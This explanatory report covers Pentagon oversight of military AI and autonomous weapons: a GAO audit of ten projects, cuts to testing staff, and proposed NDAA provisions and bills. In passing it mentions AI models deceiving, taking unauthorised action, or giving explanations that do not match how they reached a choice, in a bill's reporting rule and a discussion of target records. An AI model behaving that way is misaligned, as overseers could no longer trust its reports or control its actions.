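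GAO surveyed 10 of the department's components, which include the military services and defence agencies, about one AI project each. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026. Officials thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

Several of the projects summarised in the Russian newspaper AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники* are closely related to weapons. The Army wants sensors on its planned XM30 infantry vehicle to detect and track enemy drones, and the Navy is putting automatic target recognition on uncrewed vessels. Special Operations Command is developing software that lets air and sea drones from different makers work together.

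Only one project in the newspaper's summary clearly uses a large language model, the technology behind most frontier models. It is a Cyber Command tool in which AI agents combine data from many sources in one display. The Marine Corps is also testing a network of AI agents to help small units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters. Directive 3000.09 probably covers neither, since it excludes cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons. The audit is therefore better evidence about the Pentagon's ability to follow its own guidance than about frontier models in weapons.

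The main answers, as KJZZ and EconoTimes report them, were:

| Subject | Answers from the 10 components |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said the project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of the AI's output after deployment | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
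| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up |
| The tenet on governance | All 10 had taken at least one step |

The six components that had identified risks may be more reassuring than those that had not. Any AI that recognises targets has risks in operational use, so a team that has found none may not have looked carefully, or may have only just started.

The answers about requirements matter most for testing. Under the directive, testers check that a weapon's AI "is robust according to design requirements". If the requirements do not cover whether staff can trace how the AI reached an answer, for example, the weapon can meet all of them without anyone having checked for traceability. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR, in the report KJZZ carried, that some of the projects were at an early stage. Their teams may still add the missing requirements.

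Early timing may also explain why three components did not know about monitoring. For a weapon, however, the directive requires monitoring for changes in the weapon or its surroundings, such as a new kind of enemy decoy, that call for further tests.

### What ten answers cannot show

GAO warned that the sample cannot show how widely the findings apply, EconoTimes reports. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, the sample is so small that four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent of all the Pentagon's AI projects.

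The components also reported on their own work. Their answers show whether a team had a monitoring plan but not whether it works, and they include no failure rates. A project without requirements that match the tenets has not necessarily violated the directive, because the directive covers only weapons and the tenets apply to all AI.

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, about five months before Hegseth signed his AI strategy, so its answers can't show how the strategy affected testing. GAO did update its summaries of the projects to March 2026.

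### The people behind the guidance

GAO's findings on staff do not depend on the ten projects. The Responsible AI Division is supposed to speed up the use of AI by building trust in it through assessment, testing and monitoring, but it had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the others while the Pentagon was restructuring the office above the division. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's Responsible AI plan were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

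AI in weapons has to be consistent with that same plan, so programme managers must comply with a plan that the Pentagon has little more than half carried out. The plan also covers subjects such as training and cooperation with allies, so an unfinished effort is not necessarily about testing.

The division also runs a council where parts of the department discuss problems with Responsible AI. It did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because staff were writing guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components said that during the gap they had difficulties that working together could have eased. One risk is that components interpret the guidance differently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

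GAO made two recommendations:

- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer should define the council's roles and responsibilities and how often it meets.
- The same officer should act on the division's staffing needs.

The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports. Only eight days had passed, and GAO had set no deadline. But officials had already said they did not expect to hire, so agreeing to "address" the staff shortage may not lead to any more staff.

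GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations, including one on its AI workforce. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to that workforce or which posts needed AI skills. If that is still true, the Pentagon probably doesn't know how many of its people could test a frontier model, or how many it needs.

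As part of the restructuring, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael. Under the directive, Michael's post already oversees standards for developmental testing (the tests engineers run while still building a weapon) and has one of the three votes in the first senior review. As his subordinate, the officer now writes the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI in weapons. Michael also led the negotiations to free the department from Anthropic's limits. Having one official responsible for both speed and testing makes an independent check more important, though there may be nothing wrong with the arrangement, since he can't blame anybody else for a bad result.

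### The operational test office

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that somebody outside the service buying a weapon would judge its tests. The office's duties under the directive include setting standards for realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, for retesting them after changes and for collecting data once troops have them. The director approves the test plans of major programmes and of others that the Pentagon places under the office's oversight.

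In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. The Pentagon expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth argued that much of the office's work was redundant or went beyond what the law required. The military services run most of the tests themselves, and his order did not change their test organisations.

Testing can therefore continue, but with fewer people to judge whether the tests were realistic. This loss probably matters more for AI than for other weapons, because the most important question about an AI test is often whether the conditions were right. A service that wants its drone in the field has a strong incentive to accept 3,000 good results from the desert, so an experienced outsider is needed to ask whether the drone would also work in towns.

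In a separate report from December 2025, GAO found gaps in the Pentagon's testing policies by comparing them with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design changes and seek user feedback throughout. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the Pentagon's rules for buying software include some of these practices, but the rules behind most of its weapons spending largely do not. The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in full and five in part. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which would have required its test plans to provide for continuous user feedback, because it thought its policy already covered this.

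Putting a frontier model in a missile would therefore mean using a testing system designed for hardware on software that changes every few months. Lessons from one programme may also fail to reach the next. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies require officials to collect lessons from the AI they buy, and all four agreed.

### Strict tests with few people to apply them

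Defenders of the directive can argue that the tests already work. Nobody has publicly identified a frontier model in an American autonomous weapon, and the directive would make it very difficult to field one properly. The programme would have to define a narrow use and show that the relevant staff can explain the technology and that the system can withstand attempts to deceive it. A service that cannot produce this evidence should not get approval, so on this view a shortage of testers delays dangerous weapons instead of letting them through.

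This describes the text well but explains less convincingly why no such weapons exist. Frontier models are new to military work, small drones cannot easily carry them, and narrower software does the job and costs less. It may be that no service has asked for approval yet. There is no publicly known case of officials rejecting a frontier model, and without one it is impossible to say whether the tests or the technology kept these models out.

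Critics can answer that the required tests mostly aren't carried out, and point to the ten-person division with only three people, the halved test office and the department that couldn't count its AI staff. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that "appropriate levels of human judgment" depend on knowing a system's limits through rigorous testing and training. If nobody has done that work, an officer who approves a target has to guess at those limits.

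The evidence for this is better, but it does not show that an untested weapon has reached troops. GAO examined guidance and staffing, not weapons' test results. The services employ many competent testers whom its review did not count, and all ten components had taken some steps on governance.

The two views can be reconciled. The written tests are probably strict enough to exclude today's frontier models from free hunts if officials treat missing evidence as a reason to refuse. But the directive doesn't force them to, because it requires only "sufficient confidence" and names no failure rate. Officials with a 30-day target and few testers could decide that 300 trials are sufficient, which would show only that the weapon fails less than about once in 100 attacks. That decision would still comply with the directive. The Senate's proposed test criteria would narrow this discretion only if they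 included numbers or required officials to publish the numbers they chose.

More money for testing would help, but not with the ranked list of targets, which the directive's tests probably do not cover. GAO notes that Hegseth's strategy now describes Responsible AI as using models free of company policies that might limit lawful military use. That definition does not address how often a model is wrong, and no directive requires anyone to measure this when an officer in a headquarters relies on such a model.

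## What Congress has required and what it is considering

As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not written the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons into law, so the department could still drop the review on its own. The laws Congress has passed mostly require the Pentagon to provide information. A bill that would go further had stalled in the Senate before Democrats won control of both chambers in November.

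### What the Pentagon already has to report

The Pentagon's duties to report to Congress on autonomous weapons come mainly from two acts. Section 251 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024 requires a 30-day notice of any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons for it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 1066 of the fiscal year 2025 act requires a yearly report through 2029 on approvals and deployments.

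The notice can reach Congress after a looser directive has taken effect, so it lets Congress object to the change but not block it. The yearly report should be more useful because it ought to show whether any lethal weapon has gone through the senior review, which the Pentagon declined to say in 2023. But the Congressional Research Service doesn't mention any requirement to publish the notices or the report.

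The 2026 act deals with AI models more than with weapons. The Institute for Law & AI highlights two provisions. One creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, including "artificial general intelligence", AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The other requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses and guidelines for buying more.

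These provisions seem to contradict the Congressional Research Service's statement in April that Congress "has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability". The assessments should apply to a frontier model used at a headquarters to rank targets, which the directive probably does not cover. But assessing a model does not restrict its use, and the Institute for Law & AI's summary mentions no standard that a model must meet before an officer can rely on it.

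### What the Senate committee approved

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 NDAA, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft's rules on autonomous weapons and military AI as the committee's first attempt at regulation. According to Liang, most of the text of these rules follows a bill that two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The committee also took large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

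The draft's main provisions compare with the directive as follows:

| Provision | Compared with the directive | Does it reach frontier models outside weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Copies the standard and lists features that systems need | Probably, since the draft covers AI as well as autonomous weapons |
| "Ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force | Adds a new phrase | Probably |
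| Supervision, a way to intervene or stop, and manual control as a fail-safe | Tightens: the directive requires a way to stop an attack only in operator-supervised weapons | Probably, though these features suit weapons better than software that gives advice |
| Monitoring data for the people in control | Largely copies | Probably |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Adds | Probably |
| Compliance with the law of war, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | Largely copies | Probably |
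| Senior review | Copies the existing process into law | No, if the review keeps its present scope |
| Testing | Largely copies, but puts it into law | Depends on which systems the final law covers |
| Incident repository | Adds | Probably |
| Ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Adds | Yes |

Bloomberg Law reports that the draft essentially bans using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, so the draft could still allow a munition that searches for tanks by itself.

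The list of required features could have a larger effect. If every system must let an operator supervise and stop it, the draft would allow only operator-supervised autonomous weapons and rule out any munition that nobody can contact after launch. Kelly's bill is much looser, because it requires these features only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". If the final law includes those words, the maker of a munition without a radio could argue that supervision isn't appropriate to its design.

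Kelly's bill calls for manual control as a fail-safe when an enemy is jamming the system. A sailor beside a ship's gun can take over by hand, but jamming may cut the link an operator needs to control a distant drone. Designers could promise at most that such a drone will stop attacking when it loses the link.

Kelly's bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator "to exercise informed human agency". The commander or operator must be able to understand the setting, supervise or stop the weapon where its design makes this appropriate, and ensure that it complies with the law. The definition does not require a person to approve each attack.

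Kelly's provision would limit how far the Pentagon could loosen the directive in the update that President Trump ordered, but it would leave room for a weapon that chooses its own targets. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, overstate the provision when they write that it would effectively override Trump's June order, NSPM-11, by preventing the Pentagon from eliminating human involvement in attacks. They also overstate the order, because its public part contains no instruction to eliminate human involvement.

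The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a fair test of Kelly's bill, which would require operators to have enough information about a weapon's status and "decision logic" to understand and control it. By John Hawley's account, the officer in the F/A-18 case had lost track of the weapon's mode, so a clear display of its status might have saved the pilot. A display would have helped less in the Tornado case, where the Patriot crew understood the system's output but had no independent way to learn that it was wrong. The bill's training rules might have helped, since they would require regular tests of operators' skill at identifying targets by hand.

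O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that during the campaign against Iran, a missile struck a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. They also report speculation that Claude was involved. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar they cite, puts much more of the blame on Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, and on the officials behind it. He argues that Maven relied on old information, because the school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016.

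The directive probably does not cover Maven when it is used as a decision-support system, but the Senate's rule on records might. A record of the data behind each target would show investigators how old the entry was and whether anyone had checked it. It could also reveal what an AI agent left out, such as the patrol's report in the freight yard example, but only after the strike. Recording a frontier model's "logic" is harder than recording its data, because a model's explanation of a choice may not match the process that produced it.

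**Testing.** The draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that systems work "against adaptive adversaries" in realistic conditions, which is nearly the directive's wording. Liang mentions no maximum failure rate, so officials could still decide how many trials are enough. Kelly's bill would at least make that decision easier to criticise, because it would give the office 18 months to publish benchmarks for reliability and security.

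Liang reports that the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the office to halve its staff. If Congress gives the office more duties without more staff, weapons may wait longer for approval or testers may examine them less closely.

The Pentagon would have to keep an incident repository with data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's bill would model it on aviation safety reporting and include cases in which a system chose the wrong target but nobody fired. That is a good idea, because an error caught before firing leaves no wreckage to investigate. Collecting the data would not be enough by itself, because the Army had evidence of Patriot's errors before 2003 and did not train its crews to expect them. Kelly's bill would also require the Pentagon to circulate the lessons and brief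 Congress on them twice a year, so that someone outside the department could ask what it had done about them.

### Decisions about nuclear weapons

The draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023, according to Liang. So far Congress has adopted the principle only as a statement of policy.

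Almost everyone agrees that a person should decide whether to launch, but it is less clear what AI may do beforehand. Suppose a model combines satellite and radar data and produces a false warning that enemy missiles are on their way. The President has only a few minutes, believes the warning and orders a launch. The Pentagon would still have obeyed the ban, because a person made the decision.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would also forbid the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or carry out a launch. Neither prohibition would cover a false warning from an AI system. The bill's definition of "high-consequence" AI mentions nuclear command and communications, so the Secretary might have to require testing and senior approval for a warning system, but the text is not completely clear on this.

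Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* comes closest to addressing the problem. It would forbid removing a human from actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions, much as President Biden's cancelled framework did. An analyst would then have to review the model's output before it reached the President. This review is a safeguard if the analyst has other evidence and enough time to examine it. Otherwise, the analyst is in much the same position as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

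Kelly's bill has no provision on nuclear weapons.

### Five bills

Democrats introduced several competing bills, which range from improving the existing process to banning most autonomous weapons:

| Bill | Main approach | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Coons-Reed | Model for most of the committee's text | Republicans accepted much of it |
| Kelly-Subramanyam | The director of operational testing must certify weapons that select and engage targets without supervision | Published test standards and an office to reduce civilian harm |
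| Slotkin | A separate proposal on autonomous weapons and military AI | More specific than the committee on domestic surveillance, according to Liang |
| Schiff | Senior officials must review weapons by law, and a named commander is accountable | Drones that lose contact may not choose new targets |
| Gillibrand | Bans autonomous weapons, with exceptions mainly for defence | Senior approval for AI that recommends targets |

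Liang writes that the committee's text has less specific protections against surveillance of Americans than the other Democratic senators' proposals. This is true of the bills by Schiff and Gillibrand, but Kelly's bill does not mention domestic surveillance.

The differences are easier to see in particular cases:

| Case | Kelly | Schiff | Gillibrand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A munition that hunts for tanks with nobody supervising it | The test director must certify it | Senior officials must approve it twice | Banned unless Congress approves it by name |
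| A supervised ship's gun that fires at missiles | No certification | No senior review, unless the area it covers is densely populated or contains essential civilian infrastructure | Allowed if the Secretary certifies it and notifies Congress |
| A headquarters model that ranks targets | General design rules, but no certification | Probably excluded | Testing, written senior approval and notice to Congress |
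| An AI agent that attacks an enemy's computer network | Little effect, because "force" means physical force | Excluded from the main rules | The same approval as for the headquarters model |
| New AI software in an approved weapon | Retesting after a "significant" update | New review if the change is "material" | The Secretary must disclose substantial changes when certifying the weapon again |

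None of the three defines how large a software change has to be, so they would leave the directive's weakest point for AI weapons mostly unchanged. Kelly's bill does the most to address it by naming software updates as a reason to retest.

#### Schiff's bill

Schiff's bill copies much of the directive but leaves out the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the senior review in an urgent case. The Pentagon would have to name the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon as the person accountable for each attack or class of attacks. That partly addresses the complaint that nobody would be accountable for a machine's mistake. But a general far from the battlefield might know very little about a particular attack, and naming her would not show that she had the intent that most war crimes require.

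The rule on lost contact would restrict drones more than anything in the directive's review process. If an enemy jammed a drone's radio, the drone could finish attacking a target that an operator had already selected, but it could not choose another. Jamming is one of the main military reasons for giving drones autonomy, so the rule would take away much of autonomy's value when troops most want it. Supporters can fairly answer that software mistakes are most dangerous in a drone that nobody can call back.

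The bill would exempt certain defensive systems from its main rules when there is too little time for a person to authorise each shot, as long as death or serious injury is not a foreseeable result. The list of those systems includes weapons used only against incoming munitions "or" simply "unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters probably meant weapons that defend against drones, but the exception as written seems to cover the drones themselves.

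#### Gillibrand's bill

Gillibrand's bill would make the largest change. It would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as the supervised defence of a base or a crewed ship against a sudden attack. To field any other autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would have to explain to Congress why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job, and Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. Approval would expire after three years, though weapons often stay in service for decades.

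The bill would put the decision outside the Pentagon, but approval would be slow. Although the bill speeds up committee work and limits Senate debate to ten hours, both chambers would still have to vote and the President would have to sign. Its exceptions are also narrower than the directive's exemptions and do not include defending uncrewed ships. A space-based interceptor for Trump's Golden Dome missile defence would probably need its own resolution, even though it would fire at missiles far from any civilian.

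The conditions on the exceptions in Gillibrand's bill also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, including "fire and forget" missiles, which she may not have intended. Read literally, the bill would stop the armed forces from using homing missiles they already own until the Secretary had certified them.

The bill's strongest provisions cover frontier models. It treats target recommendation as a high-consequence use whether or not the software is part of a weapon. An under secretary or an official of at least equal rank would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the model, recorded its known failures and trained its operators. The Secretary would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before the Pentagon first used that category of AI in operations. The responsible officer would need access, as far as technically feasible, to the information behind the model's important recommendations.

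Suppliers of frontier models would also have to report security breaches to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and worrying model behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action, within seven days. The department would receive information that it may not get from an all-lawful-uses clause, without giving suppliers a say in how the military uses their models.

All three bills apply mainly to the Defense Department, so their rules on weapons would still not cover a CIA drone. Schiff's bill would extend its bans on certain uses of AI to other agencies that receive systems or data from the Pentagon, but it would not extend its senior review to them.

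### The House bill and the deadline in January

The House takes a different approach. The contents list of its bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for "autonomous kinetic capabilities", meaning autonomous systems that use physical force. Equipment standards could improve reliability, but they would not govern who decides to use force. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the House version generally friendlier to industry and the Senate's "more rigid" at times. That comparison covers both bills in full, so it is weak evidence of how either one treats autonomous weapons.

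The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Senate has not voted on its version. The committee had approved it by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting no even though the bill contained his provision. He objected to the bill's cost and to the administration's conduct over the war with Iran, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report. On 14 July a motion to open debate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Senate Democrats had blocked the bill to protest the war, according to War on the Rocks, so the failed vote does not show whether senators support its rules for autonomous weapons.

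By mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise between the two versions. The known differences include the Senate's plan for a new command, which Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) describes, and its limits on share buybacks by defence companies. Greenberg Traurig does not list the framework for autonomous weapons among the differences, but its list is incomplete, so the framework could still be in dispute. Senator Tim Kaine expected the NDAA and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine: NDAA Conference, DoD Approps Heading For Resolution On Similar Timeline*.

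Both bills expire if the President has not signed a final act before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Reed, whose proposal shaped the framework, is in line to chair the Senate committee. Democrats could then revive the framework or write something stricter, but Trump could veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. As of 12 November, Democrats had won at least 255 House seats and, counting independents who sit with them, 55 Senate seats. Waiting might therefore produce a stronger bill that is less likely to become law.

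### Should Congress codify the directive?

The Congressional Research Service says members of Congress who want more oversight could codify the directive's requirements, ask for more notifications, or restrict money for autonomous weapons or particular uses of AI. Allison McManus argues in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, that the 2027 NDAA should include robust limits.

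The best reason to codify the directive is that the Pentagon could no longer cancel the senior review or replace it without public notice. This matters more while Trump's update is pending. Codification would also help defenders of the existing rules, who often cite the review as evidence that the system works, because that evidence is much stronger if the department cannot abolish the review.

How much protection codification would provide depends on the law's details. A law that copied the Deputy Secretary's waiver would keep the review but also keep the easiest way to avoid it. The committee's draft requires systems to comply with "Department of Defense policy", which the Pentagon writes and can change, a weakness the draft shares with OpenAI's contract.

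#### Fixing rules while the technology changes

One argument against writing the directive into law is that it would lock in rules for a technology that is still changing. If Congress had done so with the 2012 version, the Pentagon could not have expanded the exemptions on its own in 2023, and it might have needed Congress to settle what "specific target group" meant. A law can also preserve mistakes. Schiff's bill copies the directive's exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, which, puzzlingly, does not require the attack to be urgent. The bill also ties the Pentagon to its AI ethics principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so later improvements would not change the legal duty.

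Congress usually passes an NDAA every year, which gives it regular chances to correct a definition, while the Pentagon took more than ten years to revise its directive. This weakens the objection. Still, a dispute over Iran held up this year's bill, and a similar dispute could delay the next correction. Kelly's bill reduces the problem for testing because it requires the test office to publish benchmarks and does not write them into the statute.

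#### Endorsing the weapons

Opponents of autonomous weapons worry instead that codifying the directive would endorse the weapons more than limit them. Liang reports that the committee largely supports the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive forbids no type of weapon. Apart from the nuclear ban, a law based on the directive could also forbid few types or none.

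Such a law would not set these critics back much legally, since the Pentagon may already build autonomous weapons, but it might do them considerable political harm. Congress has never voted on whether a machine should choose whom to kill. If it approved a process for such weapons, American diplomats could cite the vote at the UN as evidence that the country had settled the matter, and members of Congress might be reluctant to reopen it. But a ban like Gillibrand's has little chance while Trump is President, and rejecting the committee's draft would leave the critics with the directive, which is weaker than the draft.

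#### Whether the Pentagon would obey

Codification also depends on the executive branch following the law. An article in War on the Rocks, written before the election, argues that the administration has refused to follow some instructions in the 2026 NDAA and has denied that Congress has the power to limit it. It concludes that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements and has to rely on funding, oversight and even impeachment.

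People whom the government harms can sometimes sue, as Anthropic did. But if the Pentagon fielded a drone without a review that a statute required, it is hard to think of anyone who could sue. The people most at risk would be abroad, and American courts are reluctant to judge military decisions.

Congress can also put pressure on Pentagon officials in smaller ways. *Senate Bill 4784* contains two sections limiting travel money for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the post held by Emil Michael. Field notes that the Senate bill's travel restrictions apply until officials meet set objectives. A committee could place the same restriction on an official who failed to deliver the yearly report on autonomous weapons. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has promised more public testimony from senior Pentagon officials, according to Greenberg Traurig. He could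 ask them how many weapons have gone through the senior review.
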